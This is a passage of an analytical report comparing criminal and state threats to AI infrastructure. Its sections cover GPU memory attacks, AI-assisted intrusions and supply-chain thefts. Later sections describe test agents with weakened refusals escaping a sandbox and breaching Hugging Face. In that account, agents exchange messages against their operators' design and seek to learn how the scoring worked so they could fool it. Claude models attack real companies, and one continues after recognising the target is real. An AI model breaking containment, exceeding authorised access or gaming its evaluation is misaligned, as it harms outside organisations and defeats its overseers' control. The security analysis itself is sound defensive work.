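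The attack needs no special equipment and could cost only a few hours' rent, but it takes considerable skill and works only under certain conditions. The two customers must share a card and its memory, which isn't possible when the provider assigns whole cards or divides the memory between customers. Error correction must also be off. It is off by default on these cards because it slows AI software by 3 to 10 per cent and uses some memory. The attack only causes damage, so it suits a saboteur or an extortionist better than a thief.

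Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which was enough for about a year. In November 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presented a much stronger attack. On the same type of card, with error correction off, the attack flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte of memory, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data, but at this rate two or three bits in the same block sometimes flip together.

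With error correction on, the card crashed about once an hour. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep interrupting everyone else's work. The researchers also used the errors to take full control of the host computer, starting from a program with no special privileges. The preparation took about four days and the final step less than two minutes. They used rented machines for three other card types, and the provider gave them no option to switch error correction on.

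This takeover is a more serious threat than a ruined image classifier, because an intruder who controls the host can read whatever is on it. But the researchers demonstrated it on a single-user machine where the attacker could already run programs. They also found no flipped bits on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory, which leading developers' training chips use. GPUHammer had also failed on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with this type of memory. For now, the attacks mainly threaten people who rent cheaper cards. Both are laboratory results, and only a patient and unusually skilled criminal would choose them over using a stolen API key.

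### Counterfeits, diverted chips and implants

Attackers can also interfere with equipment before or between uses. Criminals have repeatedly sold counterfeits and diverted chips, but there is much less evidence that they can secretly alter AI hardware.

In May 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the Justice Department, counterfeiters in China made old devices look new and added parts to get around Cisco's authenticity checks. Some of the devices ended up in military systems. Aksoy was seeking money rather than access to those systems, but the case shows that altered hardware can reach sensitive systems through ordinary sales channels.

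Smugglers have done something similar with AI chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said others in the network had relabelled chips with the name of an invented company. Diverting chips breaks export law but doesn't necessarily harm the people who end up using them. However, the buyer can't know who handled the chips on the way.

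Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware. Malicious firmware is hard to remove because it survives when the owner erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium tested whether a firmware change could also survive when a rented server passed to another customer. Its researchers rented a whole server from IBM, made a harmless change to the firmware of the component that manages it, and gave the server back. When they rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM then began to overwrite this firmware before passing a server to the next customer. The experiment needed only a customer account, so a criminal could have done it too. In 2020 Eclypsium and another firm found that TrickBot, a widespread criminal program, had begun checking whether it could overwrite the firmware of infected computers,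 though they did not see it overwrite any.

Hidden hardware implants are mainly associated with states. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed American intelligence staff opening network equipment in transit and adding surveillance tools. Criminals have used a cruder version. In 2025 the security firm Group-IB described how a financially motivated group connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist's computer, to the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. The device, which had a mobile connection, was inside the bank. The bank's defenders stopped the group before it stole any money. A data centre's network would be vulnerable to the same attack if someone could bring the device inside, but there is no well-documented case of a non-state group building an implant into an AI server.

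### Fire and explosives

Attacking data centre buildings and their power supply takes the least technical skill. Arizona prosecutors say a 23-year-old man entered a fenced-off electrical substation in Mesa on 21 June 2026 and caused an explosion while trying to put a homemade bomb on a circuit breaker. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* puts the damage at $148,000 and reports that the substation powers a nearby data centre. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports that the man suffered burns and called the emergency services himself.

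His trial is due to begin in March 2027, and the allegations remain unproven. The charges, which include arson and burglary, don't show whether he chose that substation to stop the data centre or for another reason.

The motive is clearer in a Berlin case, although the target was not a data centre. In January 2026 arsonists burned power cables in the south-west of the city, cutting off electricity to about 45,000 households, some for days. A letter in the name of the Volcano Group, a left-wing extremist network, claimed responsibility. It named a gas-fired power station as the target and objected to AI's electricity use, among other things.

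Other attackers have damaged substations for reasons unrelated to AI. FOX 13 Seattle's *Former Tacoma man pleads guilty to WA, OR substation attacks* describes a group that attacked substations in Washington and Oregon in 2022 so that its members could burgle businesses during the blackouts. Each successful attack cut off between 1,000 and 6,000 customers, and one caused about $620,000 in damage. The group therefore did several times the harm that the man in Mesa allegedly did. But a data centre is harder to shut down this way than a shop, because it normally has backup batteries and generators.

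Seth Pendley, a Texan, made the clearest attempt on a data centre itself. In 2021 an American court sentenced him to ten years in prison for planning to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He was caught because the man who offered him explosives worked undercover for the FBI.

Excluding military strikes, there are only a handful of cases here, and only one of those from 2025 and 2026 involves a site that supplies a data centre. These cases can't show how common such attacks are. Local police and courts handle most such attacks, and a report about a damaged substation may not mention which customers it serves.

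## How much does AI strengthen non-state attackers?

An attack over the internet mostly needs skilled labour, unlike an attack on a substation, which needs someone on site. The work includes finding exposed credentials, working out how the victim's cloud is set up and picking out the data worth stealing. AI agents can now do much of this. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and that attackers now differ more in intent than in sophistication.

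If that is right, the change was quick. Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reports that attackers in early 2025 used AI mainly to work faster, for instance on code and phishing messages. The state groups that experimented with it largely failed to gain new offensive abilities. The 2026 cases are good evidence that AI saves attackers labour, but weaker evidence that it gives them skills they lacked.

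### Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters

Anthropic found that several operators who seemed to belong to the extortion group ShinyHunters were using Claude. One, a French speaker, used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps, turn them back into readable code and search them for credentials that developers had left inside. The system sent credentials that worked to a Telegram group. Those credentials, along with GitHub tokens collected by a second program, provided the initial access in most of the breaches that Anthropic confirmed for this operator.

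The huge search for credentials probably didn't depend much on AI, because the tool that looked for them is an ordinary free program and a competent programmer could automate the downloads. AI made more difference after a break-in, when the intruders faced systems they had never seen. They gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data with a particular credential, and let it examine the system, write programs and keep trying. Anthropic thinks many of the intruders did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

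An intruder's speed is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers, because it depends heavily on what the stolen credential allows. In one breach, the intruders went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. UNC6426 had needed almost three days for much the same thing in 2025. The intruder in Sysdig's case, who also used AI, became an administrator in under ten minutes.

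Another affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet, and from there took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. This is the clearest example of saved labour, since a person going through that much data by hand would have needed helpers or much more time.

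The affiliates also stole AI keys from their victims. Many thieves resell such keys, but the affiliates used them to run their own attacks. They used one key for about three weeks to attack a French retail chain and probe an identity platform, among other things. The key owner's account supplied the computing power, and the activity appeared under the owner's name.

ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed to the affiliates' success. But the French-speaking operator carelessly exposed a server's address and some of the operation's own credentials, which suggests that someone of uneven skill can now steal from large companies.

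### One activist, and one criminal who failed

A politically motivated attacker who worked alone is a clearer test of what AI can do for an individual. In spring 2026 the attacker, another French speaker, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, using only stolen AI keys for a month. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. Claude helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The attacker also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up members of the targeted movement by name.

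The campaign's headcount and duration fit OC2 on RAND's scale, but its 14 break-ins and purpose-built search engine look more like the work of several people, so OC3 might be a fairer rating. It was still well short of OC4, because AI can't give an activist the powers of a state.

A Russian-speaking criminal used AI to attack the AI industry, with less success. The attacker tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several AI providers, then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the attacker tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. AI made it easier to attack many companies at once, but it did not get the attacker into the best-defended target.

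### Six hours, and a flaw nobody knew

Google's evidence comes partly from investigations of break-ins, so it covers more than the use of Google's own models. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud and set up a team of agents there, using an AI coding chatbot and written playbooks. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. They solved technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because they worked from the victim's machines.

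ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says the attackers also used AI agents for the initial break-in, while SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker got in before building the framework. If SiliconANGLE is right, the case shows how fast agents can exploit access to a system, but not that they can gain it.

Google also said it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's description of agents that ran for hours or days with little supervision, because people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step.

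In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular free tool for administering computers, and criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

Google has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, mainly because the exploit contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's other reason is the type of flaw. The tool's developer had built in an exception that contradicted the login rules, and language models are better than traditional scanners at noticing such contradictions.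 So it is plausible that AI found the flaw, but Google has not shown that it did.

The exploit was also less powerful than "zero-day" suggests, because the attacker first needed a valid user's credentials. SiliconANGLE later called this the first "confirmed" case, which is stronger than Google's wording.

### What selected cases can't measure

Anthropic's and Google's reports may miss careful attackers, because neither company can see what a criminal does with an openly available model on a private computer. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, while Google sees the use of Gemini and the break-ins that Mandiant investigates.

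The published cases are also the most striking, and Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse". An amateur who asked a model for help and still failed would be unlikely to appear in such a report, so the cases can't show how much AI helps the average attacker. To measure that, researchers have to compare similar people working with and without AI, as in RAND's randomised trial. But such trials use set challenges, and success in these may not predict success against real companies.

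Anthropic's claim about costs is easier to accept than its claim that AI has levelled the field. It says the attacks in its report used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and phishing, and that AI mainly reduced the labour they took. Even this can change whom criminals attack. Suppose a break-in succeeds one time in ten and brings in $20,000 when it does. The average income per attempt is:

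0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000

Suppose a criminal takes in an average of $2,000 per attempted attack on a small company. If each attempt requires $5,000 worth of skilled labour, the criminal loses an average of $3,000 and leaves such companies alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attempt makes an average profit of $1,500, although the criminal is no better at breaking in. These figures are invented, but they show why small companies that were never worth an expert's time may have the most to fear.

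### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not yet know whose agents they were or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and carried out the attack.

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and had weakened their usual refusals for the tests. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store material about the exercises. They began from a base at Modal, a cloud provider. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal as saying that a customer had put a service online that let anyone run code without logging in. OpenAI adds in its August report that an agent took full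 control of that customer's container. The barriers between Modal's customers held, but the exposed service gave the agents a base for attacking another company.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload. The agents found working user tokens that people had exposed online, including 14 in one public dataset, and used tokens like these to upload a malicious dataset. This dataset made a server return some of the server's own files, which contained credentials for internal services. A second flaw let the agents hide commands in a dataset's settings. Both methods worked because the servers trusted instructions that came with an upload.

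Within 13 hours of first running code on a server, the agents had gained administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's private network.

The first announcement counted more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later analysis by Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours, from 9 to 13 July:

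17,600 actions ÷ 108 hours ≈ 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds

The number of attempts is a poor measure of skill. No one person could keep up that pace for four and a half days, but an ordinary scanning program can make far more attempts. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The agents' advantage was that they could quickly replace a failed approach with another.

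The agents did little damage considering how much access they had. Hugging Face found that they had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises, and had not altered any public models. A criminal with the same access could have tampered with models that other people download, or demanded a ransom.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents wanted the solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning, which are better evidence of motive than the logs at Hugging Face, and think the agents mainly wanted to learn how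 the scoring worked so that they could fool it. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

Criminals could not simply have repeated this attack in July. The model that carried out most of it was never for sale, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing power than its customers can buy. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model with weakened safeguards, also took part but achieved less. One of them reproduced the attack on another server, where Hugging Face's access controls stopped it from reading further secrets. Running so many agents is also expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI credits just to investigate the attack, though criminals with stolen keys would not pay for their credits.

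OpenAI nevertheless calls deliberate attacks by groups of agents a credible near-term threat. That assessment is reasonable because models have improved since July and the agents needed no help from an insider. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy are new, not the methods. This is true of the use of stolen credentials, but it underrates the agents' ability to find unknown flaws, which attackers have usually had to buy or find through expert work.

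### Can software be a non-state attacker?

The agents are not non-state attackers in the usual sense, because they are not people and nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. This made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which closed the flaws, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police, as it would have done after an attack by a gang. RAND's grades can also cover such a case, because they describe operations.

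The difference matters more for prevention, because arresting thieves or making theft less profitable would not have stopped agents that were trying to pass a test. OpenAI was in the best position to prevent the attack. Schneier on Security asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988.

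Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify, because Anthropic had told its models to break into fictional companies. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which it carried out in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

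| Model | What it attacked | What happened when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations, after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional one; it reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
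| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company, through a malicious Python package that ran on 15 real systems | Its written reasoning kept returning to the idea of a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | An unrelated company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped |

These intrusions did not require exceptional hacking. The methods were mostly basic, such as guessing weak passwords. In a trick similar to slopsquatting, Mythos 5 found instructions that named a nonexistent package, then published one under that name. Two of the three organisations in the first report had not noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Three organisations are too few to show how often such attacks go unnoticed.

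In July Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Claude Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together or hidden their actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

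In all these cases, it makes most sense to treat the software as a tool and the organisation running it as responsible. Counting the incidents as crimes by non-state attackers would make criminals look more capable than the evidence shows. But a company planning its defences should include them, since it may face the same attack whether or not anyone intended it.

### When the defenders' AI refuses

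Hugging Face discovered the breach with the help of a language model that sorts through its security alerts. Connections between several alerts revealed the intruder. AI agents then analysed the log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days.

The agents still spent a weekend inside Hugging Face's systems despite being detected. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had been slower to react than the software. OpenAI was slower still, despite having some of the best models in the world. On 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, it received the alert that led to its investigation, and it linked its agents to Hugging Face the next day.

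Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they were little help. Its staff had to submit many real attack commands to understand the attack, and the models' safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside company.

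Hugging Face complained that usage policies restricted its own investigators but not the attacker. The comparison is partly unfair, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened its models' refusals for a test, and most criminals can't do that to a commercial model. But the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates got a lot of help from Claude with its safeguards on before Anthropic banned the group. The cases show that safeguards can obstruct a victim in an emergency without reliably stopping an attacker. They don't show that safeguards are useless, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of the affiliates' requests Claude refused.

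OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models' security abilities. Such programmes work best for organisations that join before they need them. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, recommends keeping a tested substitute model ready because defenders cannot rely on getting an exemption during an attack.

Some attackers already try to provoke refusals from AI security tools. SiliconANGLE reports that Google found malware containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The requests were probably meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyze the file before it reached the malicious code.

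## How do these threats compare with those from states?

AI agents can let one activist do the work of a whole team, but they don't provide the powers of a state. Whether an attacker needs those powers depends on the target. Criminals break into ordinary technology companies every day without them. A laboratory's best model is much harder to steal if it is kept on a few closely guarded machines, so the theft may require a state's powers.

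### Five attacks, rated for gangs and states

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* has the most detailed comparison. Its experts rated an operation's chance of success from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. Non-state attackers normally reach OC3 at most.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, or tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
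| Tampering with code that the target builds into its own | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing employees or otherwise winning them over | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Gangs and states are most alike in social engineering. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, tricked its way into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung. RAND notes that the group got around some forms of multi-factor authentication, as the Russian state hackers behind the SolarWinds attack had done. Gangs and states are nearly as alike in bribery, presumably because a gang can offer an employee money as easily as an intelligence agency can.

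Zero-days separate gangs from states more clearly, though a gang can get a few. RAND gives OC3 a 4 for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day. It puts market prices at $10,000 to $2.5 million, so a gang with a budget of $1 million could buy some but could not collect dozens. Several layers of defence may stop an intruder with two zero-days, but one with fifty could get through every layer. States can also have sources that no gang has. RAND notes that China requires people who discover zero-days to tell the state before they tell the company responsible.

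States and non-state attackers differ most in their ability to place a candidate in a job at the target. An intelligence agency can give someone a convincing career history and wait years for a promotion. But the score of 1 for OC3 seems low, since that grade includes industrial spies, and a rival company could pay a loyal engineer to apply for a job.

Of the 38 vectors, OC3 has at least a 60 per cent chance of success with 13, OC4 with 18 and OC5 with 29. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC5, although RAND counts eight in its text. Six of the nine, such as getting past a building's security, require physical access or human intelligence.

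The ratings probably understate the gap between gangs and states in attacks on a leading AI company. RAND's experts assumed the target was an average technology company with only the basic defences of SL1. A gang can also score 5, the maximum, against such a company, so a state cannot score higher.

The ratings are also more than two years old. In the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, attacks through software suppliers scored highly even for amateurs, whom the earlier experts had rated 1. The newer study asked different people about know-how instead of weights, so the threat may not have grown as much as the score did. But the package attacks of 2026 make the higher score believable.

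### Money, patience and aims

Ratings of single techniques leave out how long attackers can wait, how often they attack and what they want.

| | Non-state attackers | States |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Up to about ten people and $1 million for one operation | Up to about 1,000 people and $1 billion for the few top-priority operations |
| Patience | Usually hours to months | Often years |
| Secrecy | Extortionists reveal themselves to get paid; resellers and copiers hide | Spies hide for as long as they can |
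| Zero-days | A few, found or bought | Possibly dozens at once |
| Insiders | Bribed, disgruntled or job-hopping employees | Also planted employees |
| Hardware | Counterfeits, dishonest technicians, devices plugged in on site | Also implants added to equipment in transit |
| Aims | Mostly money, sometimes competition or protest | Intelligence and military advantage, sometimes money |
| Frequency | Constant, mostly against whoever is easiest | More than 100 OC4 operations a year for each leading cyber power, but very few at OC5 |
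| Worst plausible harm | Theft or sabotage at thousands of companies through one supplier | Secret theft of a leading model, or destruction of data centres in a war |

The budgets understate the advantage of states, which reuse their tools. RAND takes $500,000 as an example of what a way into the Chrome browser might cost. If a state used it in 50 operations, the cost would be:

$500,000 ÷ 50 = $10,000 per operation

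A state can spread the price of an exploit over several operations, while a gang that bought it for one robbery would pay the full price for a single use. Each use risks exposing the flaw, so a state can't reuse the exploit forever. But in a RAND study, the median zero-day stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer first found it.

Some private companies have skills as good as a state's. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, developed an exploit that for years let its customers run spyware on any iPhone without the owner's knowledge. NSO says it sells only to governments, so it probably widens the gap between states and gangs, because a state that lacks the skill can buy it legally.

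### Four kinds of state attack and their criminal counterparts

UNC6508 is a China-linked group that spied on American and Canadian research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025. According to iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities*, it wanted information on subjects including AI, unmanned vehicles, military strategy and medical research. Google Threat Intelligence Group says UNC6508 got in through servers running REDCap, a program that researchers use to collect study data. Its malware recorded users' logins on those servers. UNC6508 remained undetected for more than a year before it used the stolen logins to enter a victim's internal network.

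Criminals have also stolen AI research, including the drug model that an extortion group took from a healthcare company. But a gang that wants a ransom has little reason to wait a year before using a working password, because the victim might change it before then.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google also suspects UNC6508 of running AI models in clouds it had broken into. This resembles LLMjacking, and criminals have also run AI agents on a victim's machines. UNC6508 seems to have wanted privacy as well as free computing power. SiliconANGLE says the models were open-weight, which meant the group could run them itself without any AI company seeing what it was doing. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, by contrast, relied on Claude, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and ban them.

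The Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Defenders who learned to detect spies' tools used to force them to spend time and money changing those tools. Automating the changes removes some of that benefit.

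Much of the campaign relied on the same methods as ShinyHunters, including phishing, stolen login tokens and bulk copying of data. But the group also targeted particular people, which is more typical of a state. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers. It then used guest records to help pick out targets such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Criminals could copy the hotel attack, but most can make money more easily.

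State groups don't always need advanced methods either. In late 2023, intruders broke into Microsoft's corporate email after guessing the password of an old test account. Microsoft blamed the state group Midnight Blizzard.

North Korean groups attack software suppliers largely for money, as criminals do. On 31 March 2026, a week after the first attack on LiteLLM, malicious versions of axios, one of the most popular JavaScript packages, were available on npm for about three hours. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group motivated mainly by money. In the cryptocurrency theft described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, North Koreans got into a company's cloud from a personal device. That theft would also be hard to tell from ordinary crime.

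In 2023 North Korean hackers used one software supplier to reach another. An employee of 3CX, which makes business phone software, installed a trading program that the hackers had tampered with, and this let them tamper with 3CX's own product. TeamPCP used a similar method three years later to get into LiteLLM through Trivy. The North Koreans were more selective than TeamPCP, which collected secrets from everyone it could reach. 3CX had about 600,000 business customers, but the security company Kaspersky found the hackers' main backdoor on fewer than ten machines and noticed that they were particularly interested in cryptocurrency firms.

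Criminals have done nothing comparable to a military strike on a data centre. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's attacks on Gulf states, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage, which disrupted its cloud services in the region. The closest non-state case is Seth Pendley's failed plan to bomb an Amazon data centre in Virginia. A small group might manage one bombing, but a state can hit several guarded sites in one night and strike again the next day.

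### Quiet spies and loud thieves

The public record can't show how often state and non-state attackers succeed, because spies conceal their break-ins while extortionists publicize theirs. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats stay in a victim's systems for years before anyone discovers them. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. CyberScoop reports that Google discovered the hacking group UNC6508 only in late 2025, about two years after the group's first known break-in. Google thinks the known victims are probably a fraction of the total.

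Correcting for this might still leave criminals ahead in numbers. In Verizon's 2026 data, organised crime accounts for 87 per cent of external attackers and state-affiliated groups for 15 per cent. Suppose investigators learn of half of all criminal break-ins but only a tenth of those by states. For every 100 cases in the data, the true numbers would then be:

Organised crime: 87 ÷ 0.5 = 174

States: 15 ÷ 0.1 = 150

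These detection rates are invented. States probably account for a larger share of attacks on AI laboratories and research institutes, because these hold information that spies want.

Public reports can also understate the threat from criminals. A company may prefer to blame a foreign government, because customers are more likely to forgive a breach by spies than one caused by a password left on the internet. Thieves who resell AI access hide for as long as they can, so many of their thefts never become public. Extortionists' boasts, however, can make criminals look more capable than they are. One group of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that it could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

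### Who could take a leading model?

One view is that states are the main danger because only they can steal the best-protected models. RAND's ratings give this some support, since the attacks that gangs can't carry out are the most useful against a closely guarded target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It adds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. If developers protect only against those two groups, they will still be unable to stop states.

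Some non-state attackers might also be able to steal model weights. A senior researcher with access to the weights belongs to OC3 and might succeed where a gang of skilled hackers would fail. A company's most valuable model is also not necessarily its best-protected one, and if the company has only reached SL2, a crime syndicate may be able to steal it.

There is also no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Google said in February 2026 that it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This is weak evidence that none had tried, because Google can't see into every company and states are good at hiding. The argument about states is most convincing for the few companies that can already stop criminals and dishonest employees. For other companies, those criminals and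 employees are more likely thieves than states are.

### Who does the most damage now?

People who worry more about criminals than about states can point to actual losses. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, and Hudson Rock matched the secrets stolen in the Trivy and LiteLLM campaign to 2,488 corporate domains. Anthropic describes another case in which an intruder broke into a software provider and took data from thousands of its customers. Victims of LLMjacking have received bills of up to $1 million. An ordinary company that uses AI is far more likely to lose money to criminals like these than to foreign spies.

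Criminals also need less skill to cause this damage than one might expect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the attacks their experts considered feasible for any attacker, such as using exposed credentials, succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes.

However, frequency and breadth don't settle which danger is greater, because one rare event could outweigh thousands of common ones. Suppose criminals cost the AI industry and its customers $1 billion a year, and that the secret theft of a leading model by a hostile state would do $100 billion worth of harm. The theft would be the greater danger on average if its chance of happening in a given year were higher than:

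$1 billion ÷ $100 billion = 1 per cent

Both amounts are invented. Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of a theft or of the harm, which depends on what the stolen model can do and what the thief wants it for. People who expect AI to become a decisive military technology will estimate much more harm and worry more about states, while those who expect rivals to catch up within months anyway will estimate less.

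### Is the distinction failing?

A third position is that separating state from non-state threats makes less and less sense. Anthropic writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found that every class of attacker it investigated worked this way, partly because anyone can now download free programs that do much of the work. If a technique can spread from a state to lone individuals in less than a year, a state's lead in hacking methods may not last long.

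States could also use access that criminals have stolen. Mandiant has seen one group pass its access to another within seconds of a break-in, and a state could buy access in the same way. It may not have to pay, since the Shai-Hulud worm posted its victims' secrets publicly. A company that loses a key to a petty thief therefore can't assume that a more capable attacker won't use it. The public accounts of the Trivy and LiteLLM thefts don't identify a state buyer, though a careful one would be hard to notice.

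Anthropic goes too far when it says that AI gives non-state attackers the capabilities that only states used to have. AI can supply much of the hacking labour that once required a state, but it can't place an agent in a company's research team, add an implant to a shipment of servers or stop the police from making an arrest. An intelligence agency would also be foolish to send the details of its most secret operations to an American company, so the state operations in Anthropic's report are probably the ones that most resemble crime.

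Knowing whether an attacker works for a state matters more after a break-in than during one, when the victim has to shut out the intruder without knowing who it is. A criminal will probably sell or publish what they took, while a spy will keep quiet and may come back. Australian police could arrest two alleged members of TeamPCP, but they can't arrest an intelligence officer who stays in Moscow.

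Even a detailed investigation sometimes doesn't settle which kind of attacker was responsible. GTG-10007, Anthropic's name for a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one member was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The group had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, which produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. RAND cites a Google count of about 30 zero-days a year detected in use by attackers. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because a possible flaw may turn out to be useless, but the group's output makes RAND's score of 2 for OC3's access to zero-days at scale look out of date.

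The group also gathered foreign military documents of the kind a state's intelligence service would want, but the break-ins its members carried out themselves were all in China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but doesn't say that a government ordered it. The students may have been working for an agency, or they may have been gaining experience in the hope that one would hire them.

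## Which defences stop which attacks?

Most defences work regardless of who the attacker is. An expired key, for example, is useless to a student or an intelligence agency. It matters more which step of the attack a defence interrupts. In a typical supply-chain attack, someone publishes a malicious release, developers install it, it steals their credentials, and the attacker uses those to run up bills or copy data. An attacker who finds a leaked key on GitHub skips the first two steps, so being careful about which packages to install won't help.

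### Stopping a malicious release at the source

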